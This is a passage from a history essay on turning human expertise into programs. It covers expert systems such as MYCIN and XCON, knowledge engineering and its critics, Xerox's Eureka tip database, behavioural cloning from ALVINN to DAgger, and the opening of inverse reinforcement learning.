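Goldberg could build the formulas without an outcome measure, but he needed the diagnoses to find out that the formulas were better than the clinicians. A researcher at the suicide prevention centre could have fitted a formula in the same way. If the formula then disagreed with the psychologist about a caller, nobody could have told whether the psychologist's attention had lapsed or he had heard something in the caller's voice that the formula left out.

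## 1965–1995: Interviewing experts to write rules

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues began building DENDRAL, a program that proposed structures for unknown molecules from laboratory measurements. Goldberg could fit a formula to a clinician's ratings without asking the clinician anything, but Feigenbaum's group depended on asking chemists, who supplied most of the program's rules. Over the next thirty years, engineers interviewed doctors, circuit designers and many others to build similar programs, which they called *expert systems*. They called obtaining and writing the rules *knowledge engineering*.

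Rules had one clear advantage over formulas fitted to past decisions. A formula had no weight for an event as rare as Meehl's broken leg, but an interviewer could write a rule for it if just one expert remembered to mention it.

### From interview to rule

The work usually went through a cycle like this:

1. The engineer interviews the expert to learn the vocabulary of the job and how it divides into smaller tasks.
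2. The expert works through a real case while saying aloud what he is thinking, and the engineer records it. This record is a *think-aloud protocol*.
3. The engineer turns the expert's statements into draft rules of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN conclude or do this".
4. The program applies the rules to a test case, and the expert examines the result.
5. If the expert disagrees with the result, the two of them work out what the rules missed. The engineer corrects them and runs another case.

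The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can voice their passing thoughts without much change to how they solve a problem, but that asking them to explain why they do each thing can change how they solve it. Frank Gilbreth's bricklayers similarly used one method when teaching and another when working.

Much of the knowledge came out in the last step. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a program that planned the assembly of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* that every discussion of a mistake produced several rules, one to correct the mistake and others to cover related situations that it had brought to the expert's mind. He concluded that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when they saw the program go wrong without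 it.

The experts were also poor judges of whether they had explained everything relevant. For two parts of the job, they swore to McDermott that they had, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts were wrong, and his team later had to replace the procedures.

### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers began in 1972, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give, often before a laboratory had identified the organism causing an infection. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe how its rules worked. One well-known rule, slightly simplified, is:

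- **IF** the patient has a primary infection of the bloodstream,
- **AND** the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile,
- **AND** the organism probably entered through the gut,
- **THEN** there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It was the expert's own estimate of how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion and was not calculated from patient data.

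MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could bear on the identity, then checked whether each rule's conditions held. If a condition depended on how the organism had entered the body, MYCIN tried any rules that could settle that, and otherwise prompted the doctor for the answer. The instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* allowed for doctors who were unsure of an answer.

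Suppose a doctor is certain of the first two conditions but only 0.8 certain that the organism entered through the gut. MYCIN took the least certain of the three conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own certainty factor:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If another rule also pointed to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.4, it closed 0.4 of the remaining gap between 0.56 and 1:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736

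Once MYCIN had a list of likely organisms, it chose drugs that would cover them, taking account of the patient's allergies and other risks.

The exact certainty factors in MYCIN's rules mattered less than one might expect. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper, who worked on MYCIN, reran ten meningitis cases with coarser factors. Even when they rounded every factor to 0, one third, two thirds or 1, MYCIN identified the same organisms and recommended the same treatment in five of the ten cases. Dawes had found much the same with random and equal weights. In both cases, most of the expertise lay in knowing which facts mattered and what they indicated.

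### MYCIN against the doctors

The best test of MYCIN, reported by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used ten meningitis patients from a county hospital. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked difficult and varied cases, and the researchers wrote a detailed summary of each. They gave the summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

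Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a program. Each judge first wrote their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two ratings count as approval below.

| Prescriber | Judges' approval | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
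| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. That was still a striking result for a few hundred rules. Its score of 65% looks worse than it was, because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

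The last column is closer to an outcome measure, since the hospital had eventually identified each organism. But a doctor can avoid missing an organism by prescribing many drugs. The doctors who treated these patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Doctors also want to limit side effects and further infections. An analyst who treated covering the organism as the only goal would have given these doctors a perfect score despite the unnecessary drugs.

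As in Goldberg's study, someone else had already noticed the facts and written them down. The researchers tested whether MYCIN could reason from a good summary, but a bad or missing observation at the bedside could still have made it fail.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as operating only in a research setting, and three years later Yu and colleagues still listed acceptance by doctors, cost and legal questions as unresolved. It covered only some infections, and few hospital wards had a computer that could run it. Doctors would also have had to sit at a terminal and type in answers already in the patient's notes.

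PUFF, a smaller program built with MYCIN's software, avoided this problem. It interpreted measurements from a lung-function laboratory in San Francisco and drafted a report for a physician to check and sign. An early version had 55 rules, and the program went into routine use. The laboratory was already producing the measurements, and somebody already had to write the report.

### XCON and Digital's computers

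The best-known commercial success was the program McDermott built for Digital, first called R1 and later XCON. Digital let customers choose their own combinations of parts, so most orders were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew diagrams for the people who assembled the machine. XCON took over much of this work. A typical VAX-11 computer had about 90 components, and XCON worked out which cabinet, box and slot each one should go in.

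McDermott started with two configuration manuals and an engineer, Dick Caruso, who had already broken the job into smaller tasks. The first prototype of XCON had about 250 rules and took three person-months to build. Five months later it had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that XCON needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

In late 1979 Digital had six experts check XCON's output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and roughly an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than the human editors normally worked out.

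XCON did worse in daily use than in testing. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports had five about equally common causes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, errors in the order as entered, and mistakes by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected about 16% of orders. The 50 test orders had covered only a small fraction of what customers might ask for.

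By the mid-1980s XCON was dependable. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and gives its accuracy as 95–98%. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year, a figure others repeated. It is hard to say how much of this came from the rules, since Digital also reorganised its work around the program.

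Configuration suited rules for several reasons. Much of the knowledge was about products that Digital had designed, so engineers could look up how many slots a part needed. The job divided into smaller tasks that the program could do in a fixed order. Within each task, XCON could always work out which part to place next, so it never had to undo an earlier step. An expert could check a finished diagram, and the factory soon found out whether a machine could be assembled. McDermott thought he was lucky to have started with the VAX-11. The older PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and he believed that Digital would probably never have adopted a program for it.

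Even here, the rules did not specify what people wanted from the job. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that it did this. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares, so a diagram of the completed machine was no use to the assemblers. McDermott and two colleagues changed XCON to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. The experts could have described every slot and cable correctly without this problem coming up, because it concerned what the diagram was for.

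### The cost of keeping the rules current

XCON's rules kept multiplying.

| Date | Number of rules |
| --- | --- |
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
| December 1980 | about 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1986 | about 3,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Some of this growth came from giving XCON more to do. According to Bobrow and colleagues, about 35% of the rules that Digital added up to 1986 dealt with new types of computer, and another 15% dealt with new tasks such as laying out cables. The remaining half refined what XCON already did.

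McDermott needed less than a person-year to get the program to the 1979 test, but turning it into the product of the mid-1980s took over 50 person-years. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers Digital assigned to XCON had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over.

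*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. That is about 3,100 rules, more than XCON had in total a few years earlier. XCON still performed well but was getting harder to change, and Digital developed a new programming language, RIME, to rewrite it in.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, telephoned the companies that had built commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third of the systems were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The main reasons were that users didn't accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Gill found that these systems had generally not failed technically or economically.

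*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is more optimistic. It counted 440 systems in use and reported large time savings. This doesn't contradict Gill, because the survey relied on publications, and companies seldom publish an article when they stop using a system.

Gill's managerial reasons are partly tied to the difficulty of codifying skill. A payroll program can keep running for years after its author leaves, but when half of an expert system's rules need changing every year, losing the person who understands them is also a technical problem.

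In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002), Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen review eight expert systems they had helped build at Nokia. One, for designing radio circuits, used rules collected from experienced engineers so that less experienced engineers elsewhere could apply them. The prototype was relatively easy to make, but keeping the rules up to date was extremely difficult, and engineers changed their goals and constraints as a design progressed. The part that survived was the graphical interface for drawing circuits.

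Another Nokia system configured telephone exchanges, a job much like XCON's. Nokia used it for several hundred deliveries, but users mostly copied a complete earlier configuration and changed it. They relied more on experienced colleagues' finished work than on rules for producing it.

### What experts leave out

In 1977 Feigenbaum attributed the slow progress to the acquisition of knowledge, which he called the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. Engineers had to extract knowledge from experts by hand, which was slow and expensive. He wanted programs to do more of this work, and learning from recorded behaviour later became one way to avoid extracting knowledge by hand.

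XCON fits his diagnosis only in part. In under a year, McDermott gathered enough knowledge for a useful program, and the expensive part was updating it for new products and unusual orders. Interviewing experts faster in 1979 could not have captured the rules for computers that Digital had not yet designed.

A related diagnosis is that experts leave out much of what they do because long practice has made it automatic. Researchers in *cognitive task analysis*, a set of interview methods for finding the decisions behind a skilled performance, have measured how much experts omit. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps built from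 detailed interviews with surgeons.

On average, the surgeons left out 73% of the decisions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. When they mentioned an action, they seldom explained how to perform it. In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after structured questions.

The figure for decisions is rough because it rests on only five decisions and three surgeons. The list also came from surgeons' own accounts, so it would omit any step that none of them could put into words. But the improvement after prompting suggests that much of the missing knowledge was what Collins calls relational, the sort that a patient questioner can draw out. McDermott's test cases also drew out this sort of knowledge, since showing an expert a wrong diagram amounts to asking a very specific question.

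Having experts write the rules without an engineer's help doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools* compared knowledge bases written by experts with those written by engineers, and concluded that mixed teams may be the best way to build large knowledge bases.

### Rules without reasons

William Clancey found a different kind of omission when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule that amounts to "if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline". The rule left out the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to the calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently. MYCIN could therefore show a student which rule it had used but not why the rule was right.

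A doctor who knows that the rule against giving the drug to children exists because it stains their teeth can tell when to break it. If a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work, treating the infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth. A program with only the rule can't make that comparison. Someone who saw only the rule might guess that the drug damages children's kidneys, and would then make the wrong exceptions.

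Other reasons were implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. One meningitis rule checked that the patient was at least 17 before it checked whether the patient was an alcoholic. MYCIN tested conditions in order, so it never asked a doctor whether a toddler was an alcoholic. The rule's author knew that the question would be absurd, but in the rule the age condition looks like one more piece of medical evidence.

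Bobrow and colleagues similarly criticize MYCIN as "shallow" because most of its chains of reasoning were short, and they add that it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. MYCIN still matched specialists on the ten test cases, but the missing reasons mattered when somebody wanted to teach from the rules, extend them or make an exception.

They probably added to XCON's maintenance costs too, because an engineer who doesn't know why a rule exists can't safely delete it when the product changes. McDermott found that adding knowledge bit by bit made the rules convoluted and harder for people to understand. In the 1980 rewrite, his team removed about 150 rules just by cutting redundancy, generalising and simplifying.

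### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, thought better interviews would not help. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that beginners follow rules, but that experts have seen enough cases that they mostly recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and see what to do. An engineer who asks an expert for rules therefore gets the ones the expert learned as a beginner and has since outgrown. On this view, a program built from such rules may become competent but should not become expert.

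MYCIN's results count against this prediction, since the judges approved of its prescriptions at least as often as the specialists'. The Dreyfuses' best reply would be that specialists working from a typed summary cannot use most of what they would notice at a bedside, so the test removed their advantage over the program. That may be true, but the program still matched experts at a task they do perform, since doctors often advise colleagues on patients they have not seen.

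The engineers also had a more basic reply: a program's rules have to give good answers, but they don't have to describe how the expert thinks. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's score partly to its always considering rare diseases and checking every risk factor, which people do badly. Digital's experts similarly said that XCON made no mistakes from inattention.

XCON is easier to reconcile with the Dreyfuses' view. People also fit 90 parts into boxes under hundreds of constraints largely by working through the constraints, so there was less intuition for the rules to miss. Nokia's cable-design system gives their view some support. Its rules could not generate a wide enough range of designs to satisfy the engineers, but it also lacked a graphical interface for correcting them, so the rules were not the only problem.

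### Knowledge as a thing to extract

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, spent several years from 1986 observing knowledge engineers in AI laboratories. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that they treated knowledge as a substance they could extract from an expert's head and put into a machine. They tended to rely on interviews and seldom watched the experts work. When interviews went badly, they often blamed the expert for being inarticulate.

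She found the same habit in how the engineers described their own jobs. When she asked what their work consisted of, they talked about solving problems and writing programs but left out meetings, teaching and keeping the laboratory running, although these took up much of their day. She argued that engineers who didn't count such things as part of their own work were likely to miss them in an expert's.

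Forsythe later studied a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. The designers had relied on doctors to tell them what patients needed to know. Many patients feared that their headaches meant a brain tumour or a stroke, but the program did not address this fear, because doctors considered the question settled once they had diagnosed migraine. Interviewing the doctors more thoroughly would not have fixed this, because the designers needed to ask patients.

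Some engineers knew more about the social side of their work than Forsythe's portrait suggests. McDermott wrote in 1981 that he had put less of his effort at Digital into AI than into helping a growing circle of people understand why the program, XCON, suited the task and why it needed a different attitude to programming. The company nearly cancelled XCON three times, partly because people expected an instant expert and saw it make mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues reply that new employees are not instant experts either.

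XCON's success is still good evidence for Forsythe's main point. Digital set up a twelve-person group to maintain the system and gave the factories a form for reporting problems. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became the program's supervisor and checked its diagrams before they went to the assemblers. The system's knowledge stayed current because these people kept talking to one another. Gill's reasons for failure, which include departing developers and unwilling users, seem to describe what happened where nobody did this work.

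### Building a model with the expert

By the early 1990s many knowledge engineers had given up the idea of extracting knowledge from experts. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a retrospective on the industry, criticises the early approach for assuming that the rules already existed in experts' heads. *Knowledge Engineering* (Studer, Benjamins and Fensel, 1998) describes the change as a shift from *transfer* to *modelling*. In modelling, the engineer and the expert build a model of the task together, test and revise it, and judge it by whether it solves problems about as well as the expert does. The expert may recognise the finished model as sensible without ever having thought in those terms.

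Clancey contributed to this change by describing more generally what programs like MYCIN did. For example, a white-cell count below a certain number is low, and a low count means that the patient's defences are weak. Patients with weak defences tend to get infections from a certain class of bacteria, which includes *E. coli*. The program first describes the case in more general terms, then jumps to a general type of answer, then narrows the answer down. The same pattern fits many other kinds of diagnosis, and a European project called KADS built a library of such patterns. An engineer could start an interview with one of these patterns and ask the expert to fill it in or say where it didn't fit.

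Xerox's Pride, a system for designing the paper-handling parts of copiers, had taken a similar approach in the mid-1980s. Its developers began by studying a group of engineers and found that none of them had all the knowledge needed. Some could produce plausible designs but couldn't analyse whether they would work, and others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The developers combined both sorts of knowledge in one general plan for designing a paper path, made up of goals, methods and constraints. One constraint required a roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller driving it, and came with advice on what to change if a design broke it. In one test, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design and proposed another that avoided them.

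A recording of any one of these engineers would have contained only part of the plan. A model that nobody held beforehand has to be tested by its results, such as whether the paper jams, because it can't be checked against what an expert already knows.

### Eureka

Xerox later tried a simpler method with the technicians who repaired its copiers. The anthropologist Julian Orr, who worked for the company, had followed them on their rounds in the 1980s. He reports in *Talking about Machines* (1996) that they often met faults the official repair instructions didn't cover, and worked out what was wrong by telling one another stories about earlier repairs.

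In *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002), Daniel Bobrow, a developer of Pride, and the sociologist Jack Whalen describe how Xerox researchers built an expert system for diagnosing faults, but technicians were more interested in help with the problems such a system did not anticipate. French technicians were already keeping private notes on their own solutions. In the 1990s Xerox gave them a shared database, called Eureka, where they could submit tips describing a fault and how to fix it. Experienced colleagues checked each tip before it was published under its author's name.

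The technicians preferred recognition from their colleagues to a cash payment for each tip, which might have encouraged people to submit many poor ones. Eureka spread from France to technicians in other countries, and John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, in *Balancing Act* (2000), put the savings at about $100 million. Brown had run the Xerox laboratory where Eureka began, so the figure deserves the same caution as Taylor's.

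Roy's machinists hid their quicker methods from the time-study men, who would have used them to cut the pay for a job. Xerox's technicians, by contrast, published their tips because a good one earned them a reputation and saved their colleagues trouble. They also chose what to record, and they or their colleagues could correct a tip that stopped working when the machines changed.

Technicians wrote Eureka's tips for other technicians, so they could leave out how to open the copier, how tight to make a screw and when a customer would accept a slightly grey copy. Eureka could therefore work despite omissions like those Sullivan measured in surgeons.

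## 1989–2011: Programs that copied recorded behaviour

Unlike a technician reading a Eureka tip, a computer program could not fill in what the tip's author had left out. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, the AI researcher Donald Michie mentions an expert loan officer who happily discussed particular clients with his interviewers but was reluctant to generalise. Michie's answer was to collect examples of an expert's decisions and have a program find rules that fitted them, a method called *induction*.

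Alen Shapiro tried this on a chess endgame. A chess master could name the half-dozen or so features he checked in a position, but he couldn't explain how he combined them to judge it, so the program learned that from examples. As in Dawes's studies, the expert mainly contributed the knowledge of which features to check.

The method still took a lot of an expert's time, and Michie compared getting that time to "persuading water to flow up-hill". For a skill such as flying, the examples could come from a log of what the expert did. Michie called this *behavioural cloning*, although Suc and Bratko (1999) think Donaldson probably did it first, in the 1960s.

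### Balancing a pole

In 1969 Michie and R. A. Chambers described a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by copying a person. The only possible actions were to push the cart left or right. The program divided the possible situations into "boxes" and counted how often the person had pushed each way in each box. When a situation from the same box came up again, the program pushed the way the person usually had.

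If the person pushed the correct way seven times out of ten in one box, the program would push the correct way there every time. Chambers and Michie argued that it could therefore outperform its trainer, because the person's errors would be "averaged out". Goldberg explained his formulas' advantage over clinicians in much the same way. Consistency matters even more when balancing a pole, since a single wrong push may bring it down. But the program, like Goldberg's formulas, would still repeat any mistake that the person usually made.

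### Learning to fly

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, applied the method to a much harder skill, flying a simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the experiment in detail. Three people each flew 30 times. All followed the same seven-stage plan: take off and climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right, turn back towards the runway, line up with it, descend, and land. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action along with measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. A flight could produce up to 1,000 entries, and the full log had about 90,000.

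The log didn't show what the pilot was reacting to. People take at least a second to respond to something sudden, and pilots often act on where they expect the aircraft to be. The researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short time earlier, but they could not know whether the pilot had acted on that state.

They built a separate autopilot from each pilot's flights. For each stage, an induction program produced four *decision trees*, one for each control. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in an action. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevator, the control that tilts the nose up or down, amounted to two rules:

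- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- Otherwise, if the aircraft is moving, pull the stick back hard.

With these rules, the nose usually rose to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own figure, because the autopilot reproduced the human delay between deciding and acting. But someone reading the rules might think that the pilot was aiming for 4 degrees, so even a short, readable rule that worked could give the wrong idea of the goal.

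The best autopilot flew the whole plan and landed, but it had not learned the plan from the recordings. The researchers had divided the flights into stages, and hand-written code decided when to move from one stage to the next. The comparison with the pilots was fair, since they also knew the plan, but the purpose of each stage came from the people who set the task and not from the recordings.

### Steadier than the pilot, but brittle

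The autopilots flew very smoothly. A pilot's log contains many slips and many corrections after lapses of attention. The induction program removed branches of the tree that had little data behind them, which seems to have removed most of these inconsistent actions too. Researchers called this the *clean-up effect*. According to *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, cloned autopilots also kept a simulated F-16 under tighter control than the person they had copied. Michie cites a 1994 review by Urbancic and Bratko that found the effect in all four tasks it covered: pole balancing, flying, operating a crane and scheduling telephone lines.

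The same review found that the best clones came from the records of a single person. Averaging had helped with Goldberg's clinicians, probably because they were all estimating the same number. Skilled operators, however, can use different methods. One pilot holds altitude by adjusting the throttle, and another by tilting the nose. Both methods work, but a clone that combines half of each may not hold altitude.

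Cleaning up the expert's behaviour can also remove something useful. Michie describes a version of the pole-balancing task in which players scored mainly by how often they took the cart across the middle of the track. A clone of an expert player stayed near the middle, as the expert did, but balanced the pole more accurately. It scored poorly because it made fewer of the errors and corrections that would have carried the cart over the line. Michie remarked that nobody had told the clone "what else besides mimicry is the object of its exercise". The clone would have improved on the expert if the aim had been to keep the pole steady, but the recorded movements alone could not show which wobbles were mistakes.

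Bain and Sammut report that a clone could also fail completely in a situation outside its training data, because it had no representation of the goal its actions were supposed to achieve.

In CHURPS, one attempt to fix this, an expert estimated how strongly each control affected each goal. The method also needed much more detailed goals. For the left turn, the pilots' instructions were to head back towards the runway until the compass read between 140 and 180 degrees. For CHURPS, someone also had to specify the roll, pitch, airspeed and climb speed during the turn, with a tolerance for each. The resulting controllers were smoother and more robust, but the method required some of the questioning of experts that cloning was supposed to avoid.

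Another method, GRAIL, learned the pilot's goals and the effects of the controls separately, both from the log. Its take-off program was 65 lines long and came from one flight, compared with 221 lines from 30 flights for ordinary cloning. But by 2001 it had not yet managed to land. (Other researchers were by then trying to infer goals as reward functions.)

### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau was training a neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Under these limited conditions, it did about as well as the university's best conventional program, and it trained in half an hour, while the conventional program had taken many months to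 develop. But the artificial roads were a poor substitute for real ones, and a network trained on gentle curves steered poorly at a sharp bend.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a human's driving instead of artificial roads. While a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to match each camera image to the driver's steering direction. About five minutes of driving was enough to train it.

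A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording contained no examples of getting back there. The network was bound to stray at some point, and it would then encounter a view of the road it had never trained on. A long straight stretch caused another problem, because after training on many similar images the network could lose its ability to take curves.

Pomerleau therefore used software to create examples of mistakes. It shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for the shift. Each real image became 15 training examples, 14 of them showing a mistake the driver had not made. To keep new training from erasing what the network had learned, Pomerleau kept a varied set of 200 examples and mostly replaced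 the ones the network already handled best.

With this training, ALVINN could drive on stretches of road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until they reached the end of the road or a difficult junction.

Pomerleau could use geometry to calculate the right steering for a shifted image because he supplied the driver's immediate goal himself, which was to follow the road. That goal was not enough at a fork, where the first version sometimes produced two directions, one for each branch, and swung between them. A picture of a fork doesn't show where the driver wants to go, so Pomerleau planned to add a map.

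### How small errors add up

Goldberg's formulas could not drift this way, because a bad rating for one patient did not affect the next patient's test scores. But a driver's steering changes the next view of the road. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much error this can add.

Suppose a task has T steps, and that a policy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Each step costs at most 1. If a mistake never affected any later step, the expected extra cost would be at most T × ε. But after one mistake, the policy may be in a situation that the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A single mistake can then cost as much as T, which gives

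extra cost ≤ T × (T × ε) = T²ε

| Length of task | Error rate | Limit if mistakes do not compound | Limit if they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Making a task ten times as long raises the limit a hundredfold. The limit in the second row is useless because the total over 100 steps can never exceed 100.

The formula gives a worst case, though, and not a forecast. To reach the full 100, a policy would have to go wrong on the very first step every time and never recover. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and everything after it still fails, the expected number of failed steps is

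100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

A real driver who strays a little can usually steer back, so the total error may be much lower still. But a policy can steer back only if it has learned how, and good drivers seldom demonstrate this.

### DAgger: going back to the expert

ALVINN's shifted images would not help with most other skills, because few mistakes are as easy to simulate as a van half a metre too far to the left. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a more general method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

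1. The expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For each situation the policy got into, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
4. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
5. They repeat the process from the second step.

They tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A person demonstrated the steering. Training the ordinary clone on more of that person's laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after fifteen.

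"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" (2011) reports the same gap in Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each move, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A program trained only on recordings of the expert's play had no examples of how to get unstuck, so it often stayed pressed against an obstacle. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in the early rounds, but they then learned how to get out from the moves the expert chose for those situations.

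Ross and colleagues also showed when DAgger avoids the T² problem. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost then grows roughly as u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. If u is 5, the limit on the extra cost for a 100-step task with a 1% error rate is about 5 instead of 100. If nobody can recover from a mistake, as when a tool has cut too deep, u may be close to T and the advantage disappears.

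DAgger made the expert a participant again. McDermott had relied on experts' corrections to find XCON's missing rules, and DAgger made such corrections routine. It needs an expert who is available and willing to answer, often about situations they would never have got into themselves. Footage of Kirubakaran packing aprons can't show what she would do with one that a robot had jammed halfway into its wrapper. Somebody would have to ask her, and she would learn from the question what the footage was for.

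With DAgger, the expert's answers would still only be actions to copy. A chick sexer who hid his possible mistakes would presumably keep hiding them when sexing new birds for DAgger.

### How far later methods have reduced the problem

Robots that learn by imitation still drift, but less than they used to. In *WorldToken* (2026), the success rate was 33 to 39 percentage points higher with the largest set of demonstrations than with the smallest. But variety seems to matter more than quantity. *Physical AI* (2026) cites a study in which robots coped better with new places after training in more environments and with more objects, while the benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off, much as it did with the expert's kart laps.

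Many robots now use *action chunking*, choosing a short series of actions at once instead of one at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that this helps mainly because the robot acts on an earlier observation, made before it had drifted as far. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can replace the repeated questioning of the expert that DAgger requires. The noise pushes the expert off course, so the recording includes the recovery that Pomerleau had to simulate.

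Developers also train robots on the robots' own practice attempts. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. Its developers tried it on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, it more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failure rate. The training still included experts' corrections, and someone had to decide what counted as a success, such as how neatly the laundry must be folded.

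## 1998 to now: Inferring goals from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves undetermined

With DAgger, an expert supplies more actions to copy but not the aim behind them. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inferring that aim, in the form of a reward function, from the behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that scores well on it.

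Russell and Andrew Ng defined the problem precisely in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The analyst knows which situations can arise, which actions are possible in each and where each action leads, and has a record of what somebody did. The task is to find a reward function under which that behaviour would earn the largest possible total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

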